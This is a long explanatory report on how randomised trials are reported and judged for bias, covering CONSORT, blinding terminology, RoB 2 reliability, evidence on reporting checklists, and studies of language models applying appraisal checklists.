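In an invented trial of a drug for back pain, investigators assess 260 people. They exclude 60, of whom 35 don't meet the entry criteria, 20 decline and 5 have other reasons. They randomise the remaining 200. The rest of the diagram would contain these numbers:

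| Stage | New drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated to the treatment | 100 | 100 |
| Never received it | 3 | 1 |
| Stopped taking it | 19 | 1 |
| Lost to follow-up | 8 | 3 |
| Excluded from the analysis | 22 | 2 |
| Analysed | 70 | 95 |

The patients excluded from the analysis are those who never started the treatment or stopped taking it. Most of the excluded patients in the drug arm stopped because of side effects. All the excluded patients came to the final visit, and none of them are among the patients lost to follow-up.

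The paper reports that 42 of 70 patients (60%) recovered with the drug and 38 of 95 (40%) with the placebo, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval about 5 to 35). Without the diagram, a reader might see only that the investigators analysed "165 patients who completed treatment".

The diagram shows that 30 patients are missing from the drug arm's result and only 5 from the placebo arm's. If none of these 35 recovered, the recovery rates among everyone randomised would be 42 of 100 on the drug and 38 of 100 on placebo. The difference would shrink to 4 points, with an interval from about −10 to 18. That assumption may be too pessimistic, since some of the missing patients probably did recover. But the diagram lets the reader see that the claimed benefit depends heavily on what happened to them.

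The diagram also separates patients lost to follow-up from those the investigators chose to exclude. The investigators may never learn what happened to the 8 patients lost from the drug arm, but they know the outcomes of the 22 they excluded, because those patients came to the final visit. A reader can therefore reasonably ask for an analysis that includes those 22.

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of trials in general medical journals, which found that articles with a flow diagram described what happened to participants much more thoroughly than articles without one. The diagram may not explain all of the difference, because more careful authors may have been more likely to include one.

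### What CONSORT leaves to others

CONSORT does not score trials or forbid any design. The closest it comes to a ban is saying that authors should not call a trial "random", or even "quasi-random", if they assigned patients by alternation or date of birth. The main checklist focuses on trials with two parallel arms, and separate extensions cover other designs, such as trials that randomise whole clinics or give each patient both treatments in turn.

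CONSORT's developers hoped it would influence how people run trials. The *CONSORT 2010 Statement* argues that investigators who must report openly can't publish an inadequate trial without exposing its weaknesses, so they have a reason to design a better one.

That argument holds only if reports are truthful, and CONSORT has no way to check that they are. Authors can satisfy item 4, on data sharing, by stating how others may request the data, but during the covid-19 pandemic many authors who said they would share their data did not. Conflict-of-interest disclosures have the same problem. In one study that Hopewell and colleagues cite, 102 of 203 authors of industry-funded trials had undisclosed conflicts, as did 35 of 115 authors of trials without industry funding.

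## Why does "double-blind" not tell readers who was blinded?

Authors use "double-blind" to mean different things. The label may cover patients, their carers and whoever measured the outcome, only two of these groups, or someone else, such as the statistician. An assessor using RoB 2 has to answer separate questions about these three groups, so the label alone is not enough. Under CONSORT, authors should state who was blinded, but many papers still give only the label.

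### What physicians and authors think it means

*Physician Interpretations and Textbook Definitions of Blinding Terminology in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Devereaux, Manns and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 91 internal medicine physicians at three Canadian university hospitals in 1999. The physicians said which of six groups they thought a double-blind trial would blind: patients, health care providers, data collectors, people who judge outcomes, data analysts and the people who write the paper. They gave 17 different answers. Only 38% of them (95% interval 28% to 49%) gave the most common one, so two physicians picked at random would have agreed at most about 30% of the time.

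Looking the term up would not have helped much. The researchers also checked 25 textbooks and found nine definitions of "double-blind", the most common of which accounted for 43%. Physicians agreed more about "single-blind", which 75% interpreted the same way, and much less about "triple-blind", for which the most common interpretation was shared by 18%. The textbooks gave seven definitions of "triple-blind", all equally common at 14% each.

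The people who run trials also disagree about what "double-blind" means. Haahr and Hróbjartsson (2006), in *Who is blinded in randomized clinical trials?*, surveyed the authors behind a random sample of 200 blinded trials published in 2001. The 130 who replied gave 15 different working definitions, and they typically believed their own was the most widely used. This may be why the label has lasted so long, since an author who thinks everyone shares their definition has no reason to spell it out.

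### What the papers disclose

Many trial reports that use the vague label "double-blind" don't clarify it by listing the groups that were blinded. *In the dark* (Montori, Bhandari and colleagues, 2002) examined 200 trial reports, 40 consecutive ones from each of five leading journals. For each of the six groups in the physician survey, fewer than a quarter of the reports stated explicitly whether that group was blinded. Eighty-three of the reports used the label "double-blind", and between them they described eight combinations of blinded groups. According to *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020), 41 of those 83 named no blinded group.

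Haahr and Hróbjartsson found much the same in their sample of 200 papers, 156 of which used the label "double-blind". Of those 156, 56% didn't describe the blinding status of anyone in the trial, and only three (2%) described it for patients, health care providers and data collectors.

In their questionnaire, 101 (97%) of the double-blind trials whose authors replied had blinded the patients and 93 (89%) the health care providers, so a reader who assumed that both groups were blinded would usually have been right. But 20 trials (19%) had left patients, providers or data collectors unblinded. Hopewell and colleagues repeat this figure in their guide to CONSORT 2025, in wording that could suggest that these trials blinded none of the three groups. The figure must mean that at least one group was unblinded, because 97% of the trials blinded the patients. At most 14 trials left patients or providers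 unblinded, so in at least six of the 20 only the data collectors were unblinded, and they may be the most important group to blind for an outcome such as a pain score.

Haahr and Hróbjartsson warn that the authors' answers may be too favourable, so there could be more gaps than they reported. But Lang and Stroup note that several studies have found trials that blinded people adequately but left the details out of the paper, much as the cancer trials did with allocation concealment.

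Reporting seems to have improved since 2001, though from a low level. In *Definitions of blinding in randomised controlled trials of interventions*, Penić, Begić and colleagues examined 622 trials published in seven highly cited anaesthesiology journals from 2014 to 2016. "Double-blind" was still the most common description. According to Hopewell and colleagues, 14% of the papers explicitly stated the blinding status of patients, health care providers and data collectors, and the rate rose from 10% to 26% over the period. Only one paper gave the blinding status of everyone the researchers looked for. Penić and colleagues also surveyed the trials' authors. Only 40 of 231 replied, and they again disagreed about what the terms meant.

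Reporting of blinding varies between fields. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, a review of physical, psychological and self-management treatments for pain, found that 53% of trial reports stated whether patients, providers, outcome assessors and statisticians were each blinded. Blinding is difficult in these trials, so authors may have more reason to discuss it. Even so, 13% of the reports didn't state whether the patients were blinded.

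### When the registry and the paper disagree

A reader who finds only "double-blind" in a paper may not be able to rely on the trial's registry entry for the missing details, because the two sources often disagree about blinding. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Discordant Information on Blinding in Trial Registries and Published Research*, compared the two sources for 1,340 trials and found at least one inconsistency in 80.6% of them. They compared the information on whether patients, clinicians, data collectors, outcome assessors and data analysts were blinded, and on whether the trial was open-label, meaning that it blinded nobody.

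Those trials came from reviews of drug side effects, and industry had funded 85% of them. To see whether the result held more widely, the researchers checked a random sample of 98 registered trials on any topic and found inconsistencies in 71.4%. The small sample makes the 95% interval wide, roughly 62% to 80%, but even the lower end is high.

In these percentages, Zhang and colleagues counted missing information as inconsistency. They classed a trial as inconsistent if the paper reported blinding and the registry entry didn't mention it, if the registry entry named only some of the blinded groups, or if neither source mentioned blinding. The 80.6% is therefore the share of trials for which a reader couldn't confirm the full blinding status by comparing the two sources. The share with actual contradictions must be smaller, but the overall figure doesn't show how much smaller.

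The results for cancer suggest that a good part of the inconsistencies come from papers that don't mention blinding. Cancer trials had about three times the odds of an inconsistency, and 69% of the cancer papers didn't specify blinding status. Many cancer trials are open-label, and their authors may not have thought to say so. Under the study's rules, such a trial counted as inconsistent if its paper didn't mention blinding, even if the registry entry was correct.

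When a paper and its registry entry conflict, the registry entry may be wrong. Investigators may change their plans and forget to update the entry, or interpret its fields differently from a journal editor. Registry entries can also be incomplete. For example, the papers in the larger sample reported 79 cases of blinded data analysts that the registries didn't mention. An assessor should therefore read both, and may need to write to the investigators if the two disagree about whether a group that matters for the result was blinded.

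### Why a standard definition would not be enough

Miller and Stewart (2011), in *The blind leading the blind*, accept that people misinterpret the terms but want to keep them. They propose standard definitions of single, double and triple blinding for everyone to use consistently. Keeping the terms is attractive because researchers already know them and a short label fits in a title or abstract.

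The difficulty is that a trial can blind many different people. Lang and Stroup count 11 groups in the literature: patients, care providers, data collectors and managers, trial managers, pharmacists, laboratory technicians, outcome assessors, outcome adjudicators (who confirm that an event meets the trial's criteria), statisticians, members of the committee that monitors safety, and the people who write the paper. If "double-blind" means that a trial blinded exactly two groups, the number of possible meanings is:

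11 × 10 / 2 = 55

Many of these pairs would be odd choices, and few trials need to consider all 11 groups. But the five groups that experts most often recommend blinding (patients, care providers, data collectors, outcome assessors and statisticians) still make 10 pairs. A standard definition of "double-blind" would cover one pair and leave the other nine without a name. Hopewell and colleagues report that, in practice, researchers surveyed by Haahr and Hróbjartsson had blinded 18 different combinations of people.

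The number in the label doesn't reliably show how many groups were blinded. In *The Landscape and Lexicon of Blinding in Randomized Trials*, Schulz, Chalmers and Altman (2002) define a double-blind trial as one that blinds three groups (participants, investigators and outcome assessors). They justify "double" by noting that the investigator and the assessor are often the same person. But some researchers call a trial "triple-blind" when different people fill those roles, so using a separate assessor could change a trial's label even though the same roles are blinded. EUPATI's *The concept of blinding in clinical trials*, an educational page for patients, uses "double-blind" when participants and study staff are blinded and "triple-blind" when the data analysts are too.

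People would also have to notice a new standard. Authors who already believe their own definition is the usual one are unlikely to check, and readers couldn't tell which authors had adopted the standard. It also wouldn't clarify papers published before the change.

Lang and Stroup propose dropping terms such as "double-blind". Authors would instead call a trial "blinded" or "unblinded" and give the details in a table. They also suggest using "blind" as a verb, as in "we blinded caregivers and data assessors", because the writer then has to say who was blinded. They considered replacing "blinding" with "assignment concealment", which describes more accurately what the investigators hide. They decided against it partly because the phrase was awkward and partly because they thought authors would not give up a word that readers take as a sign of quality.

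Schulz and colleagues take a position between the two. They let authors use "double-blind" if they define it, but say the important thing is to state who was blinded and how. CONSORT has moved towards this view. In 2010 it told authors to abandon the terms, according to Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*. In its 2025 guidance, it objects only to using them without a definition. One model passage in the 2025 guide calls the trial double-blind, then lists who didn't know the treatments and mentions two exceptions, the clinical supply staff and certain safety staff.

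The choice between these positions matters mainly when a paper uses the label without such a list, because the label adds almost nothing once the list is there. Without the list, Miller and Stewart's approach would help only if nearly all authors followed the same standard, and the surveys give little reason to expect that. Lang and Stroup's "blinded" is no more informative by itself, since it would also apply to a trial that blinded only its statistician, so their proposal depends on the table.

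### The "Who Knew" table

Lang and Stroup's table has a row for each group and columns for who the group was, what information the trial withheld from them, how it did so, and whether anything compromised the blinding. Six groups are compulsory: the person who assigns patients to treatments, the patients, the caregivers, the data collectors and managers, the outcome assessors, and the statisticians. Authors add rows for anyone else they could have blinded. If one person has several roles, those roles share a row.

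To see what this adds, suppose that the intensive care unit from the earlier example repeats its painkiller trial with a placebo. The same nurses still give the drug, collect the data and score the patients' pain. Their report might include this invented table:

| Group | Information withheld | Method | Blinding compromised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person assigning patients | The next assignment | A central computer released it after enrolment | No |
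| Patients | Their own treatment | Placebo infusion with the same colour and volume | No |
| Nurses (caregivers, data collectors and outcome assessors) | Each patient's treatment | Infusion bags with a different code for each patient | Yes: the drug visibly slowed the pulse of 22 patients |
| Statistician | Which arm received the drug | Arms labelled X and Y | No |
| Pharmacist | Nothing | Not blinded, because the pharmacist prepared the infusions | Not applicable |

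The unit could defensibly have called this trial "double-blind" or "triple-blind", but neither label would have shown that the nurses scoring the pain could probably guess the treatment of 22 patients. With the table, someone appraising the trial can see that the use of a placebo may not be enough to answer RoB 2's question about whether the outcome assessor knew the treatment.

The column for withheld information is useful because people can be blinded to more than the treatment. A radiologist reading scans, for example, may also not know the trial's purpose or the patient's age and medical history. The column would also suit a language model that grades answers, which might not be told which model wrote each answer but still be told what result the researchers hope to find.

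The table has some weaknesses. Its first row concerns allocation concealment, not blinding. Lang and Stroup propose the table with 15 co-signers, but present no test of whether authors fill it in accurately or whether it helps readers understand trials. The last column is the hardest to complete, because investigators may not know that the blinding has failed. Monaghan and colleagues mention researchers who deliberately compared pills to work out which was which, and patients who found each other on social media and pooled what they knew.

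### Why a correct guess proves little

Investigators can test blinding by asking patients or doctors to guess the treatments at the end of a trial and checking whether they do better than chance, but they seldom do. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) cites two reviews in which 2% and 8% of blinded trials had tested the blinding. In those reviews and a third, blinding passed such tests half the time or less. However, recovery alone can prompt a correct guess, which can affect the results considerably.

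Suppose that 100 patients receive a drug and 100 a placebo, and that nobody can tell the two apart. The drug works, so 60 patients recover in the drug arm and 40 in the placebo arm. At the end, everyone who has recovered guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo". The results would be:

| | Guess "drug" | Guess "placebo" | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug arm | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Placebo arm | 40 | 60 | 60 |

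The patients had no information except their own recovery, yet 120 of the 200 guesses (60%) are correct. By a standard statistical test, the odds of so strong a link between guess and treatment arising by chance are about 1 in 200, so the investigators might wrongly conclude that the blinding had failed.

Now suppose that the drug doesn't work but often causes a dry mouth. Sixty patients in the drug arm have a dry mouth, and so do 40 in the placebo arm, for other reasons. All of them conclude that they are taking the drug, and this belief leads them to report feeling better. The guesses and reported recoveries would be the same as in the first trial, so the end-of-trial test can't show whether recovery caused the guesses or the guesses caused the reported recovery.

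More refined statistics have the same problem. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) describes Bang's index, which scores guessing separately in each arm from −1 to 1, with 0 for perfect blinding. When every patient makes a guess, the index equals the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. In both invented trials it would be 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in each arm.

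Prior expectations can distort the guesses further. Webster and colleagues recount the example that Sackett used against these tests, a stroke prevention trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. The clinicians had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone would work better, so they assumed that the patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective. The clinicians' guesses therefore partly reflected their expectations. People who have broken the code may also not want to admit it by guessing correctly, as Schulz and colleagues point out.

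CONSORT 2001 asked authors who had evaluated the success of blinding to report how they did it, but CONSORT 2010 dropped the request. Webster and colleagues think this went too far. Their main example is a trial in which vitamin C appeared to help with colds. The vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet, and the patients who remained blinded showed no benefit. Webster and colleagues argue that if the researchers had not asked patients to guess which treatment they were taking, readers would have wrongly concluded that vitamin C worked.

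The example is persuasive mainly because patients could identify the pills by taste, whether or not they recovered. The comparison among patients who remained blinded is weaker evidence. If some patients guessed "vitamin C" because their colds had cleared up quickly, leaving them out would remove some of the best results from the vitamin arm and make a real benefit look smaller.

Webster and colleagues also reply to Sackett's example, arguing that the clinicians' mistaken hunches are worth knowing about because they could have biased the result if they differed between the arms. That is a fair point, but the test then measures people's beliefs, and a high score still doesn't prove that the trial leaked information. To help separate the causes, Webster and colleagues suggest asking people why they made their guess. A patient who mentions a dry mouth gives more reason for concern than one who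 mentions feeling better, although neither may know for certain what prompted the guess.

Testing the blinding method before the trial avoids much of the ambiguity, because no results exist yet to influence the guesses. Lang and Stroup recommend checking in advance how similar the treatment and placebo are, and EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved* says that some pre-trial assessments may reduce the risk of unblinding. In the vitamin C trial, a few volunteers could have tasted both pills before anyone caught a cold. This check would miss side effects that appear only after weeks of treatment, so investigators would still need to record those during the trial.

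## Do reporting checklists and risk-of-bias tools work?

To test whether a reporting checklist works, researchers have to compare papers written with and without it. CONSORT is 30 years old, and many papers still call a trial "double-blind" without saying who was blinded, but papers might be even vaguer without the checklist. A risk-of-bias tool needs different tests, because its ratings are of little use if trained people disagree about them or if the flaws it covers don't affect results.

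### Does a checklist improve reporting?

Most of the evidence concerns journals that endorse CONSORT. Endorsement ranges from publishing a supportive editorial to requiring authors to submit a completed checklist. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, which together covered 16,604 trials. The reviewers used 27 measures of reporting: the 22 items then on the checklist, four details of blinding and a total score. Trials in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27.

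The 25 comes from the 29 evaluations that compared endorsing with non-endorsing journals, and only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level. Still, some of those five matter for judging bias. Papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61), and 1.59 times as likely to explain how the investigators generated the random sequence. If 30% of papers in other journals described concealment adequately, a ratio of 1.81 would mean about 54% did in endorsing journals.

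These comparisons can't show that endorsement caused the improvement, because nobody randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT. A journal that endorses it may also employ more statisticians or attract better-run trials, and either could make reporting more complete. Some evaluations compared the same journals before and after endorsement, which removes many of these differences, but reporting may have been improving over those years anyway. Hopewell and colleagues accept that the review can't prove a causal effect. The review may also understate what a checklist can do, since Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether editors at endorsing journals checked that authors had followed it.

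Randomised trials avoid confounding, and in several of them a checklist or reminder made little difference. The largest is IICARus, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019). It tested ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal experiments, by randomising 1,689 manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE*. In one arm, the journal told authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where they had addressed each item. The other manuscripts went through the usual process. Neither the authors nor the peer reviewers knew about the trial, and blinded assessors scored the 672 accepted papers.

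No paper in either arm complied with all 38 parts of the guideline. Full compliance was the trial's main outcome, but it was too demanding to reveal a modest improvement. Only one individual part improved significantly. With the checklist, 74% of papers described how the animals were kept, including details such as food and lighting, compared with 52% without it. In both arms, 19% of papers described blinded outcome assessment, which matters far more for bias.

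Authors had returned the checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in that arm, so refusal doesn't explain the result. But nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could fill one in and leave the paper unchanged. The trial could also have missed smaller gains, because Hair and colleagues chose its sample size to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a given part. In an unplanned analysis, 42% of papers in the checklist arm reported whether the animals had been randomly assigned, compared with 29% in the other arm.

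A checklist tailored to each trial did no better. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a randomised trial at more than 40 journals, in which some authors revising a manuscript could use a tool that combined CONSORT with the extensions relevant to their design. Overall, their papers were no more complete than those in the control arm. All the journals already endorsed CONSORT, so authors may have thought they had complied, and the combined list may have been too long. The tool also gave no instructions on how to meet each item.

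Reminding peer reviewers did not help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials, one on papers with trial results and one on published protocols. In both, journals emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly. Among the 243 results papers, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. For the 178 protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

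More specific help has had better results. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight core items and wrote to the authors about whatever was missing. One sample request was to specify who was blinded, not just call the trial double-blind. After revision, these manuscripts adequately reported about 1.4 more of the eight items than the others (95% interval 0.3 to 2.6), and blinding was among the items that improved most.

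The trial was very small, and the journal rejected six of the manuscripts before their authors could revise them. Blanco and colleagues reasoned that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success, so they invented final scores for those six, with higher scores for manuscripts that were originally worse. This choice is debatable in a study of how authors revise. Each check took 87 minutes on average, which helps explain why journals prefer to send a form.

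Reporting guidance can also help authors while they are still writing. In the COBWEB trial, reported in *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015), 41 graduate students each wrote six parts of a paper's methods section from a real trial protocol. For three of the parts, chosen at random, the students saw the relevant CONSORT item, a list of what to include and an example. The parts written with this help scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, against 5.0 for the rest (difference 2.1, interval 1.5 to 2.7).

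The parts on blinding and outcomes did not improve significantly, though each comparison for a single part involved only 41 texts. The students were also summarising someone else's protocol and had no stake in the result, whereas real authors may have reasons to leave out a weakness. The trial therefore shows that prompts help people who forget an item or don't understand it, but it did not test their effect on authors who would rather not disclose something.

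### Do trained raters agree?

Two assessors who rated trials at random would sometimes give the same rating, so the raw percentage of agreement makes a tool look more reliable than it is. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors each rate 20% of results "low risk", 60% "some concerns" and 20% "high risk". They would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 44% of results. If they agree on 53%, kappa is (0.53 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.16.

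In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) found the same kappa for overall RoB 2 ratings. Four raters independently assessed one outcome from each of 70 trials, taking an average of 28 minutes per outcome. By a common convention, a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair" and up to 0.60 "moderate".

| What the raters judged | Kappa | 95% interval |
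|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.53 |
| Deviations, for the effect of assignment | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| Deviations, for the effect of adhering | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| **Overall rating** | **0.16** | **0.08 to 0.24** |

The raters agreed most about randomisation, where papers often state the relevant facts, and hardly agreed about deviations from the intended treatment. Agreement on the measurement domain fell between agreement on missing data and on selective reporting. A disagreement in one domain can change the overall rating.

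According to an interim report on the same study, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues' *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, the raters had medium to high expertise but did no joint practice beforehand. The study therefore measured how the tool performs when people have only the official guidance.

A second study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), tested whether preparation helps. Four raters used RoB 2 in a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. They first practised on five trials, and kappa for the overall rating was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. They then wrote a document explaining how to answer each signalling question for this condition and treatment. With it, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11. The time per trial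 fell from 168.5 minutes to 41, although the practice and writing had taken about 40 hours.

The rise to 0.42 is encouraging, but the document may not have caused all of it. The study had no comparison group, the raters gained experience throughout, and the 11 later trials may have been easier to judge.

Raters can also agree and still be wrong. If a team's written instructions contain a mistake, as those of D'Souza and colleagues seem to, everyone who follows them will make the same mistake. Two teams with different instructions could each reach a high kappa and still rate the same trial differently, and readers who compare their reviews would not know why.

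A simpler tool can produce much better agreement between raters, but it may barely distinguish one trial from another. Mickenautsch, Rupf and colleagues (2022), in *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool*, report near-perfect agreement (0.95) for their own instrument, which originally had three yes-or-no criteria. The same comparison gave figures between −0.07 and 0.34 for the first Cochrane tool. But when researchers applied the three criteria to 683 trial reports in restorative dentistry, they rated all but two as low quality, and raters can easily agree when ratings hardly vary. The 0.95 is also a coefficient related to kappa that, unlike ordinary kappa, doesn't mark raters down for using one category nearly all the time.

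### Do the flaws go with larger effects?

Consistent ratings are useful only if the flaws they record affect results. Researchers test this with meta-epidemiological studies, in which they take many published meta-analyses, divide the trials in each into those with and without a flaw, and compare the effects reported by the two groups. Because the trials being compared come from the same meta-analysis, their treatments and patients are at least similar.

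The usual measure is the ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other. In an invented example, some trials of a drug to prevent relapses are blinded and others aren't. In both kinds, 500 of every 1,000 placebo patients relapse, so their odds of relapse are 1.

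| | Relapses per 1,000 on the drug | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded trials | 444 | 444/556 ≈ 0.80 |
| Unblinded trials | 410 | 410/590 ≈ 0.695 |

ratio of odds ratios = 0.695 / 0.80 ≈ 0.87

A ratio below 1 means that the trials with the flaw report more benefit. According to Mickenautsch and colleagues, a 2012 study by Savović and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.87 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.96) for trials in which double-blinding was absent or unclear. The 13% exaggeration that people usually cite applies to the odds ratio. In the invented example, the drug seems to prevent 56 relapses per 1,000 patients in the blinded trials and 90 in the unblinded ones, so the apparent benefit is about 60% larger. By the same ratio, a drug that did nothing would seem to prevent about 35 relapses per 1,000 patients in unblinded trials.

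MetaBLIND, a 2020 meta-epidemiological study by Moustgaard and colleagues, found no average difference in treatment effects between trials with and without blinding of patients, carers or outcome assessors.

One explanation is that blinding matters less than most methodologists believe. Another is confounding, which affects both studies. Investigators choose whether to blind a trial, and those who don't may also conceal allocation badly or lose more patients. These flaws could create an apparent effect of blinding, and other differences between the trials could hide a real effect. A third study, by Martin and colleagues in 2021, gives some reason to suspect confounding. It found a ratio of 0.91 across 467 critical care trials, and trials without double-blinding reported larger effects even on deaths. An outcome assessor can't easily misjudge a death, so either the unblinded staff treated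 the two arms differently or these trials had other problems.

Imprecision may also have contributed. Only meta-analyses that contain both blinded and unblinded trials are informative, and dividing the trials by who was blinded and what they measured leaves few for each comparison. An average of no difference could then be compatible with a substantial bias. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, and a large bias limited to a few kinds of trial may barely change it. Mickenautsch and colleagues note that the exaggeration in the 2012 study was greater for subjective outcomes, as one would expect from RoB 2's measurement questions.

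The 2012 study also combined data that used different definitions of "double-blind", and it counted trials that were unclear about blinding as unblinded. Some of those trials may have been properly blinded but badly reported.

In *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues (2018) examined both actual blinding and the label "double-blind" in 540 trials of dental and other oral treatments. Trials that had not adequately blinded both patients and assessors reported effects 0.19 standard deviations larger than trials that had (95% interval 0.06 to 0.32). When the researchers sorted the same trials by whether they had been described as "double-blind", the difference was 0.09, and the interval (−0.05 to 0.22) included zero. The two intervals overlap considerably, so this doesn't prove that the label is a worse guide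 than the details of the blinding. Inadequate blinding of assessors alone was associated with a difference of only 0.06, which chance could explain.

None of these studies settles how much blinding matters on average. The multiple sclerosis trial described earlier avoids confounding, because its blinded and unblinded neurologists examined the same patients, but one trial can't show how often unblinded assessment creates an apparent benefit. It still seems reasonable to keep blinding in a risk-of-bias tool and to have assessors judge, as in RoB 2, whether it could have mattered for the particular outcome. But the evidence doesn't justify subtracting a standard 13% from every unblinded result.

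Some other flaws are also linked to more favourable results. Among 202 drug trials, those that departed from a standard intention-to-treat analysis had a ratio of odds ratios of 0.80 (interval 0.69 to 0.94), which supports asking, as RoB 2 does, whether the analysts kept patients in their assigned arms. Trials with fewer than 100 patients had a ratio of 0.67, further from 1 than the figure for double-blinding, but RoB 2 has no domain for trial size. Small trials may look better because they are often run less carefully, or because investigators publish them mainly when the results are favourable.

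These two figures come from a table that includes only statistically significant findings. Mickenautsch and colleagues extracted 104 sets of results from 38 studies and excluded 53 because they showed no significant effect. That suited their purpose of finding new criteria for their instrument, but it makes the table a poor guide to how often flaws matter.

### Can language models apply these instruments?

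Because a rating can take half an hour or more and people still disagree, using a language model is appealing. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, built a system that finds relevant passages in a trial report and has a model propose an answer to each RoB 2 signalling question. They tested four models against human assessments of 245 trials in children. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given the full paper, achieved an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 would mean it matched every human answer.

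The models rated trials too harshly. On a further 276 trials, the system on its own rated 101 at high risk of bias, whereas people who reviewed and corrected its answers rated 47 that way. The strongest models answered "no information" too often, even when the paper contained the answer. RoB 2 often counts that response against a trial, so a few of these responses are enough to give a sound trial a worse rating.

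The human answers are an imperfect standard, however, so a model's answer that differs from a human assessor's is not necessarily wrong. When two of the experts independently assessed the same 20 papers with the system's help, their kappa on the signalling questions was only 0.40. That figure may overstate how much they would agree unaided, because both saw suggestions from the same model.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier and none was a reasoning model, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do. Better models would still have to answer questions that experts interpret differently.

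van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, turned this problem to use. They worked with GRoLTS, a 21-item reporting checklist for studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. Five language models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that experts had already rated. The researchers then looked at the items on which models and experts disagreed most.

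The language models and the experts often disagreed because of how the items were worded. For one item, raters had to judge whether the authors reported the number of people in each group for all the statistical models they had tried. When a paper gave the numbers for only some of those models, the language models tended to answer "yes" and the experts answered "no". The researchers split the item in two, one about the final statistical model and one about the full set. They also replaced vague terms with concrete ones, removed follow-up questions that began with "if", and dropped four items.

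On the post-traumatic stress studies, kappa across the five models and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.60. For the best model, GPT-5 mini, agreement with the human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.73. Some of that gain was automatic, since dropping items that cause disagreement raises the average even if the remaining items are no clearer. The researchers also reused the original human ratings, matching them to the new items where they could, so the study doesn't show that people agree more with each other when they use the revised checklist. In two other fields, the revised version reached a similar kappa of about 0.6, but nobody had tried the old version there for comparison.

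Higher agreement on individual items did not always produce better rankings of whole studies. As GPT-5 mini's kappa on the post-traumatic stress studies rose, the correlation between its ranking and the human ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Van der Kuil and colleagues suggest leaving well-specified items to models and ambiguous ones to people. Rankings based only on the items with high agreement matched the human rankings better, with correlations of roughly 0.58 to 0.93.

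## What do existing standards for AI research ask, and what did an audit of alignment papers find?

Alignment researchers could build on existing standards. Machine learning conferences require authors to complete checklists, and since 2025 several groups have published standards for reporting tests of AI models. Most of these resemble CONSORT more than RoB 2, because they cover what authors disclose and leave readers to judge the risk of bias. The closest thing to a tool for judging alignment papers is a code of research practice from July 2026, which its author has tried on eight papers.

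### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy on submitting code in 2019. In 2020 it began to require statements about the wider impact of the research. The organisers then covered both concerns in a single paper checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) presented it as a way to make authors think about these matters while writing. Most questions were about transparency, such as whether authors had described the limitations of their work. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for that alone.

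The current NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "NA" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. In 2021 they could leave the checklist out of the published paper. It now appears with the final version, and the conference rejects submissions without one before review, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. In its guidelines for one track, NeurIPS (2026) still tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

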